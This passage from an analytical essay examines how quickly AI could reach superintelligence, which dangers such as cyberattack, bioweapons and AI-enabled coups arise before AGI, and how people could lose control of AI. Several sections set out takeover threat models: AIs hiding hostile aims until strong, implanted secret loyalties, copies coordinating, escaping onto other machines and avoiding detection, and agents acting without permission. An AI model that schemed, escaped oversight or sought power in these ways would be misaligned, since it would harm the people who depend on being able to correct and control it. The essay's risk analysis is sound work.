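Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, is especially important in the model. Faster coding helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of ability quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

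In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the project estimated a 30% chance that getting from the automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. His model had given 26% and 43%, and he raised those figures mostly because it left out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Getting from AGI to superintelligence, as the project defines them, would take less time, because AGI comes several milestones after the automated coder.

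The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled the speed-up from AI research. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their median dates for the automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Modelling choices can evidently shift these dates by years, so the intervals are probably less reliable than their precision suggests.

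In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier and that it expected a somewhat slower transition to superintelligence. The revised model accounts for the need to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, which makes very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would stretch the stage from automated coder to top-expert AI to at least six months. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would add time.

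The August update also offers a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. But the starting figure is very uncertain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04-fold as something like a lower bound. The growth rate is based on surveys that asked employees to judge their own productivity.

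### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

AI already does a large part of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues write that, by Anthropic's newer index, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in how capable they look.

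Handing a quarter of the work to AI does not make research much faster. If that quarter used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. To double its pace this way, it would have to hand over half the work. AI may also help people with the rest, so the real gain could be larger, but the index measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done.

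The leading models' rate of improvement has hardly changed. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026 (Epoch AI data insight, September 2026). Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. If AI had made research several times as productive during 2026, one would expect a faster rise, though the full effect on released models could take some months to appear. AI might also have helped without speeding up progress, if research was getting harder at the same time.

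On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help supplements human researchers but does not replace them. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

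Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, have tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They mean that AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in chips or human staff. Their condition is a product of three terms, which must exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is how much faster software improves as research effort grows. They put it at about 1, because both have been growing roughly threefold a year.
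- how much research effort rises with each point on Epoch's index, which no one has measured directly.
- how many points each gain in software adds. They put this at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain, which is the 15 points for a tenfold gain again.

Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra index point has to raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI's help as close to nothing in February 2025, 16 points earlier. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

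The fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Labour, including coding, is only one part of research, so total effort rises by less than staff productivity.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. The threefold yearly growth in software comes from a 2024 study of basic training. Ho's 2026 estimate, which covers every stage of development, is tenfold. If that were right and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The calculation makes it unlikely that AI progress is already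 feeding itself, but the margins are too wide to rule this out.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to strengthen. AI helped researchers far more when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 than when GPT-2 replaced GPT-1, and models are beginning to do more than write code. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a project better than its researchers did. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 a newer one, Mythos Preview, did better 64% of the time. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are "likely approaching" it. They say that by mid-2028 AI might be able to do research projects that last months, because in METR's data the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024.

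Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI can't yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that this ability is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In May, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both statements are about automating AI development, which may not cause an intelligence explosion if r turns out to be low.

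### Spurts and narrow gains

Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system that depends on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half the computing power and AI improves one until it needs almost none, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. After that, it improves no faster than people can improve the other process. Some kinds of software also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

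An acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. The feedback depends on AI getting better at AI research, where results are easy to check because researchers can measure, for instance, whether a program runs faster. AI could improve quickly at this, programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at work such as managing people or running a hospital, where good results take longer to recognise. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that it could spread if, for instance, the AI discovered a way to learn new tasks from very few examples.

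### Could the continuation still be long?

No one has shown that AI progress is sustaining its own acceleration, and the best available calculation suggests that the feedback is still too weak. Reaching superintelligence could therefore take many years if r is below 1, chips for experiments are scarce, or some of the research still can only be done by people.

But the weakness of the feedback in 2026 is poor evidence about the period after AGI, if AGI is as the Charter defines it. By then AI would be doing much or all of the research, and the central estimates of r, though uncertain, suggest that progress would accelerate. METR says it can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Lifland forecasts that the passage from the automated coder will more likely than not take under three years. OpenAI's plan to study each system before building the next would be hard to carry out at that speed.

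Altman's claim is more plausible if AGI arrived around 2025, as his undemanding definition implies. Adding three years to Lifland's median date of mid-2030 for the automated coder gives about 2033, so the continuation would last about eight years. But AI's ability to improve itself would change little for most of that time, with the largest changes at the end.

The answer also depends on which abilities matter. If progress accelerates only in some areas, AI could far surpass humans at AI research, programming and finding software flaws within a few years, while superintelligence across virtually all tasks remains a decade or more away. A long wait for superintelligence would then give people little extra time to prepare for an AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers.

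## Which dangers need neither AGI nor superintelligence?

Altman's third claim was that many safety concerns do not arise at AGI, but some dangers depend on what an AI can do in a single field. Somebody who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs an AI that is good at hacking, whether or not it can also handle customer complaints. Because AI abilities are uneven across fields, a system can become dangerous in one field while it falls well short of AGI overall.

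### Cyberattack

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models with dangerous abilities into two levels. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open up new routes. It does not release a High model until it judges that the safeguards are good enough. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

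In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition mentions any ability outside cybersecurity, so a model could meet one of them without being close to AGI.

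OpenAI's models improved quickly at this work. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises, and three months later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it.

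Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the test material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

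OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, using a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. An outside tester, Irregular, also found an improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on current, off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws, Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed at most of the medium tasks, so "Critical" does not mean that it can break into every system.

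OpenAI put Astra at its highest danger level for cyberattack while the model was failing more than half of its business workflows. The danger therefore came before AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines it.

#### The UK's attack simulations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated company networks to see whether a model can carry out an entire attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulation with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

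In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before. The two versions shared a name, so a model can become considerably more dangerous without the company announcing a new one.

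The simulations are easier than real attacks because they start with the attacker already inside the network, have no defenders, and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. The danger was still small when Altman spoke in December 2024, and it reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical 21 months later.

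Developers probably can't avoid this danger by leaving hacking out of the training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks cyberattack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company working towards AGI will build a model that is good at hacking before it gets there.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the newest models' abilities follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. AISI disagrees about the pace. It had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. On either account, the danger grew over many months rather than arriving all at once.

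### Biological weapons

AI could help somebody make a known biological weapon or develop a new one. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for each danger, and both thresholds also cover chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with expert members, produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

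Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. CB-1 mostly requires an AI to find, explain and apply what specialists already know, which current models do very well, while CB-2 would require it to contribute to new research. CB-2 is therefore closer to the stricter definitions of AGI, although it still requires expertise in only one field. No one can check Anthropic's judgement directly, because the decisive experiment would mean making the weapon.

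OpenAI also uses its High and Critical levels for biology. In July 2025, seven months after Altman's remark, it released ChatGPT Agent with a High rating for biological risk, as Axios notes. These ratings rest heavily on what models know, and knowing how to do laboratory work is different from being able to do it.

#### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus does not cause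 disease. The staff who judged the results did not know who had AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with AI succeeded at growing human cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

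This null result is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

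The participants in the trial started with the models available in June 2025, which often gave wrong answers in the task that depended most on design. They rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and people have had more practice in using them. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain these and organize the work alone, and the trial did not test whether AI would help with that.

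The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, because it tested beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help a trained team considerably more than it helped these students.

The case that AI becomes dangerous before AGI is therefore weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. An AI can attack a computer by itself, but a biological weapon still requires a person with hands-on skill. Even a modest increase in the number of people who could succeed would matter, though, because one success could kill a very large number of people.

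### Seizing power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They note that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, for example, an attempted coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader would no longer need the people who might refuse.

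Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or an army could replace its staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty to themselves into its systems, and that loyalty would stay hidden until other institutions, including the armed forces, relied on the systems. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to superhuman AI abilities in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, and use them to gain power step by step.

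The premise that AI can replace people comes closest to requiring AGI. If AI did most of a ministry's work but still needed an official to approve each order, the official could refuse. But AI would probably not become able to replace every profession at the same time. Engineers may come first, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and a company's leaders would then need fewer accomplices to give its models a secret loyalty. Soldiers may come last, because replacing them takes robots as well as software. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so a coup that relied on robot soldiers might come some time after AGI.

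Partial replacement could also make a coup easier. Suppose a security service has 20,000 staff and AI takes over 95% of the work. The remaining 1,000 people could still refuse an illegal order, but a leader would find it much easier to choose 1,000 loyal people than 20,000. The risk would rise gradually as AI took over more jobs, well before it replaced everyone.

Exclusive access needs the least general ability, because the advantage over rivals could be in a single field. Persuasion may be one such field, since AI already outdoes elite debaters in short text conversations, but cyberattack is a clearer example. OpenAI is initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also leaves a few people, including OpenAI's own staff, with an ability that almost nobody else has. For this reason, Davidson and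 his co-authors want AI companies to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. Protecting against misuse by outsiders can therefore conflict with protecting against misuse by insiders.

No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument is a forecast that depends on an ability AI does not yet have. There is much less evidence for this danger than for cyberattack.

### Can ordinary defences absorb these dangers?

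A sceptic can accept all this and reply that these are ordinary security problems. Societies already live with hacking, dangerous pathogens and the threat of coups, and better attacks usually lead to better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view of misuse.

The reply is strongest for cyberattack, because defenders can use the same models on their own systems first. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for faults, and found and fixed several real ones. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits.

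Defenders have limited time for this. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI adds that open models may not match the latest jump as quickly. Still, criminals may have their own model with a dangerous ability about half a year after that ability appears in a restricted one. A company that installs updates within days can use that time well, but it doesn't help a hospital whose software is no longer maintained.

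The restrictions on the closed models are imperfect too. In tests that tried to trick Astra into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI also runs separate software to detect misuse, so the real chance should be lower.

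Biological threats are harder to defend against. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people had already died or fallen seriously ill. The main protection is that the laboratory work is difficult, as the trial's participants found. AISI has also found that developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, but that further training might undo the effect.

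The reply fails most clearly for a seizure of power, because the people who might abuse the AI may also run the defences. A ministry's security team can keep criminals out of its computers, but can do little to stop the minister it takes orders from. The defences against a seizure of power are laws, courts, rival institutions and AI systems that refuse illegal commands. Countries have long relied on most of these, but they work partly because governments need people who can refuse orders.

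Even where defences can cope with a danger, they have to be ready when it begins. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Astra was neither a superintelligence nor, by the Charter's definition, an AGI.

### What Altman's wording allows

Altman's remark that "a lot of the safety concerns" do not come "at the AGI moment" allows for exceptions. Cyberattack is a serious danger that begins before superintelligence, and biological weapons probably are too. He named both fields in a Bloomberg interview a month later. Read literally, his remark even fits them, since dangers that arrive before AGI do not come "at the AGI moment" either. But this is no reason for calm, because earlier dangers leave people less time.

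Concentration of power is a more awkward exception. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reports that in September 2026 Altman named the two ways AI progress "could go very badly": people lose control of AI, or AI gives enormous power to one person, company or country. On a podcast quoted in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he linked loss of control to systems "unbelievably more capable than we are". But he described concentration of power as somebody becoming "way too powerful relative to everybody else", without naming a level of AI ability. A relative advantage doesn't require superintelligence, and the argument about coups suggests that a decisive one could come at around AGI.

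"A lot of" allows for exceptions, but these are large ones, including attacks on critical computer systems, some biological weapons and possibly the end of a democracy. Loss of control is the only one of the gravest dangers Altman names that could still plausibly not begin until superintelligence.

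## Could people lose control to AI no more able than they are?

If AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to take control from them, the danger of losing control could begin before superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, and more recently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have described a takeover by an AI smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs of ordinary human ability could take control if there were enough of them. People might also lose control without a takeover, by handing decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back.

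### One mind that out-thinks everyone

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder dominate the whole world. His argument that an AI could gain such an advantage and use it runs roughly as follows:

1. One AI project pulls far ahead of the others, most likely because its system starts to improve itself.
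2. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The system's goals differ from what people want. Bostrom thinks almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a very clever AI need not be a kind one.
4. Taking control would serve those goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown.
5. The system behaves well until it is strong enough to act.

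Superhuman ability matters most to whether the AI could win and keep its plans secret. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, lists the abilities Bostrom has in mind, including AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money and designing weapons. A system vastly better than people at all of these would not need many copies of itself or many allies. But superhuman ability does not strengthen the claim about goals, since a weaker AI could have the same goals.

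Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every four months, the leader's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. But suppose progress accelerates from that rate, as in the standard model of self-improvement when r is 2. By the leader's tenth doubling, its software has doubled six times in the past three months, so it is 64 times as efficient as the rival's. Without an intelligence explosion, several companies would probably have comparable systems, and Bostrom's argument would be much weaker.

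In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI through training and cannot choose its goals directly, so a superintelligence would end up with goals nobody intended. They argue that pursuing almost any such goals would use up resources that people need to live, and that the superintelligence would win the resulting conflict. Their argument does not require one AI to be far ahead of the others. They compare the conflict to playing against the best chess program, where a person can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison is weakest where chance or missing information limits everyone, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it does in many fields.

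Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would almost certainly lose to a superhuman AI, and that this ends trial and error. Developers can correct a weak AI that turns against them and try again, but nobody would get a second attempt after failing with an AI strong enough to win. If weaker AIs could also win through greater numbers, the last chance to learn from mistakes would come earlier.

### A population that outnumbers its makers

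Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with human-like skills want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, and asks whether they could succeed. He imagines a first system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. His figures come from the low-cost end of the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power such a system would need:

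- Training the system takes about 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second.
- The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds in total.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year each.

The number of AI copies Karnofsky estimates could run at once is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training had taken four months, the same computers could run nearly a billion copies at once. Karnofsky thinks the number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research that made each copy cheaper to run. Each might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a financial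 trader. He concludes that a hostile population of this size would be "a civilization-level problem" even if none of the copies were smarter than a person.

### The calculation with today's models

Karnofsky's calculation works because, in his figures, training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Developers now get much of a model's ability by letting it think for longer about each problem, which Toby Ord and others call inference scaling. If the first AGI depends on this, its owner can run far fewer copies than Karnofsky calculated.

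The table keeps Karnofsky's figure for training and raises the computing power each copy uses. It assumes that a modern AI chip does about 10^15 operations a second and that effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues project.

| Computing power per copy, compared with Karnofsky's figure | Copies running for a year | Chips per copy | Years of growth until 300 million copies |
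|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 300 million | A tenth of one | None |
| 100 times | 3 million | 10 | 2 |
| 10,000 times | 30,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 million times | 300 | 100,000 | 6 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers, based on today's running costs, falls between the first two rows. Training may also take less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. If the first AGI needed only 10^28 operations to train, every copy count in the table would be 100 times smaller.

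Three million skilled AIs would be about as numerous as the US armed forces and could still be extremely dangerous. Thirty thousand could do enormous damage to computer networks but would be far too few to overpower humanity by numbers alone. They would have to be much better than people at something decisive, or wait for computers to improve.

Inference scaling therefore weakens the claim that the first AGI would run as a huge number of copies from the start, but it does not remove the danger. It might give people a few years to respond, if they noticed the problem.

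### What the copies would need

Even 300 million copies would threaten nobody unless they shared aims opposed to ours, coordinated with each other, controlled resources that people could not switch off, and went unnoticed until they were strong enough.

#### Shared aims

Karnofsky leaves the question of motive to other posts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed an answer in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. He also argued that far more goals would lead a system to seek influence than would match what its developers intended.

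Christiano also gives a reason for hope, which is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default.

If training had given a model a hidden aim, all of its million copies would probably have it, because they have the same parameters. Their other aims could differ, since companies give copies different instructions and jobs, such as helping a lawyer or running a warehouse. The similarity that makes copies poor at catching each other's mistakes would also make them better at conspiring. Models from rival companies are less likely to share aims, though their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

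The argument's weak point is therefore its assumption that the AIs' aims would be opposed to ours. Good behaviour in training can't show whether they would be, because an AI seeking influence would behave well too.

#### Coordination

Coordination is probably the easiest requirement to meet. Karnofsky notes that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. Copies of one model might need fewer messages than people do, since each can guess what the others will conclude from the same evidence.

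Current agents are unreliable at coordinating. The agents on MoltBook often failed at trivial coordination, although they had no common project. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack had one, and they cooperated without permission. In Christiano's theory, people could lose control to AI systems that had not agreed on a plan in advance. He describes many automated systems that each behave well while it is in their interest and stop when a crisis changes their incentives. In his account, one failure makes others more likely, until people can't recover from them all at once.

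#### Resources

People own the computers and the power stations, so they could in principle switch the AIs off. Karnofsky thinks this would make a takeover harder without preventing it. AIs could recruit human allies through promises, threats or deception, and the allies could rent servers in their own names. AIs inside a company could exploit security flaws to use its machines for other purposes while appearing to do their jobs. With even one safe base, they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people. Governments might hesitate to attack a base that could do serious damage in return.

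The harder problem for the AIs would be keeping their computers running after a takeover. Chips wear out, and power stations need fuel and repairs, so AIs that defeated humanity before they could do this work themselves would soon lose their computers. AIs no more able than people could not quickly invent a robot workforce, so they would need human workers for years, and those workers could refuse.

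Karnofsky replies that people would build the robots for the AIs. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to put it in charge of vehicles, drones and other military equipment. The AIs would mostly behave themselves while their numbers and power grew, like a discontented population that doesn't revolt until it sees a chance to win. On this account, a takeover by human-level AI would depend heavily on how much people had already handed over to it.

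Keeping AGI on a few computers would help, but a single escaped copy could then break into other machines, multiply, and find large amounts of computing power with no other AGI competing for it. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's phrase for such a world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The first copy to escape would need somewhere to run and great skill at hacking, a level AI is already reaching. A copy that fits on a tenth of a chip could hide almost anywhere, while one that needs 1,000 chips would be much easier to notice.

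#### Escape from notice

A conspiracy of AI copies becomes stronger as it grows, but also harder to keep secret. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance each year of giving the plan away. Among 300 million copies, that means about 300 leaks a year. Among 30,000, the chance of even one leak in a year is about 3%, but 30,000 copies are too few to win by numbers. Superhuman ability adds a great deal to the danger here because a superintelligence might avoid this dilemma. It could be powerful without being numerous, and it would make fewer mistakes.

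Expensive copies would be easier to watch as well as to find. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each.

But leaks would help only if people acted on them. Karnofsky expects AIs to be caught stealing or lying now and then without the world giving up AI. He thinks there would be warning signs, but notes that in civil wars people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly. Christiano worries that if people deal successfully with small failures, there might be no medium-sized one to alarm them into acting. The incidents of 2026 led AI companies to pause some work, but not to stop releasing models.

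#### Defenders with their own AI

Governments and companies would also have AI, which they could use to detect and fight hostile systems. Karnofsky accepts this balance-of-power argument against many fears about new weapons, but he thinks it fails if the defenders' AIs share the attackers' aims, because people would then face the combined strength of all the AIs.

Christiano says the defences, which he calls an "immune system", have to understand more than the systems they police. Once those systems are more sophisticated than people, the defences must run on AI, and their developers would train that AI under the same pressures that might produce influence-seekers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* adds that every later AGI must also be safe, or existing AGIs must be able to stop it.

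A balance of power among AIs is more reassuring if they are no smarter than people, because human experts can still check much of what the defending AIs do and compare answers from different developers' models. The defence would fail if nearly all models had the same fault, which is possible but much less likely than one model having it.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no conspiracy. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace humans in almost all of these roles, institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people.

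In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence over what the economy produces. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, which can ignore their people more easily than states funded by taxes. An automated police force would also remove officers who might refuse an order, even if no one were planning a coup.

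The argument also covers culture. Harmful ideas have so far been limited because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could write, spread and develop ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might survive without healthy human followers. This part is more speculative, since most AI writing is still for people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people have little influence over what happens, though investments or state payments may make them richer than ever. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people may struggle to meet basic needs even while the economy thrives. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

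#### Why AGI-level workers might be enough

Firms have a reason to remove people from decisions, even when people improve them, if human review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an AI approves a company's orders and a human reviewer checks 40 of them a day for $400, or $10 each. If the reviewer's corrections save $15 an order, the company should keep the reviewer. If they save $6, a rival without a reviewer makes slightly worse decisions but saves $4 an order overall.

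When AI is much worse than people at a task, having a person review its work is usually worthwhile. Once AI does the task about as well as the reviewer, most corrections save little, and review mainly adds cost and delay. AI can therefore replace the reviewer without being superhuman, if it is about as good and cheaper. Where mistakes do little harm, it can replace the reviewer even if it is worse.

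Other pressures also encourage replacing people with AI. Employers pay minimum wages, social security contributions and payroll taxes for people, but mostly not for AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which leaves firms with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

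Full disempowerment would take much broader ability than replacing one reviewer. As long as AI can't do some essential work, the people who do that work keep some bargaining power. An AGI that could do only office work would leave builders and nurses with jobs, and they could still go on strike. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists the level of competence behind gradual loss of control as "variable". That label is reasonable for the start of the process, but people would probably lose control of a whole society only to AI that could replace them in nearly every important role.

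#### Getting what people can measure

Christiano describes another way to lose control slowly. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, and badly for goals such as actually preventing crime. AI will make trial and error much more powerful, which will widen this gap. A police force that optimised for fewer complaints might eventually hide its failures and discourage people from complaining. For a while, people could correct this with better measures. Later, the system would become too complicated for them, and they would need AI to correct it, but that AI would also be trained on measurable goals.

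Christiano thinks there might be no clear point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and much of the trouble would look like ordinary lobbying or bureaucratic failure. AI would have to be good enough for people to rely on its reasoning over their own. AI at about human level in most fields could be good enough if it were also fast and cheap.

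#### Would people let it happen?

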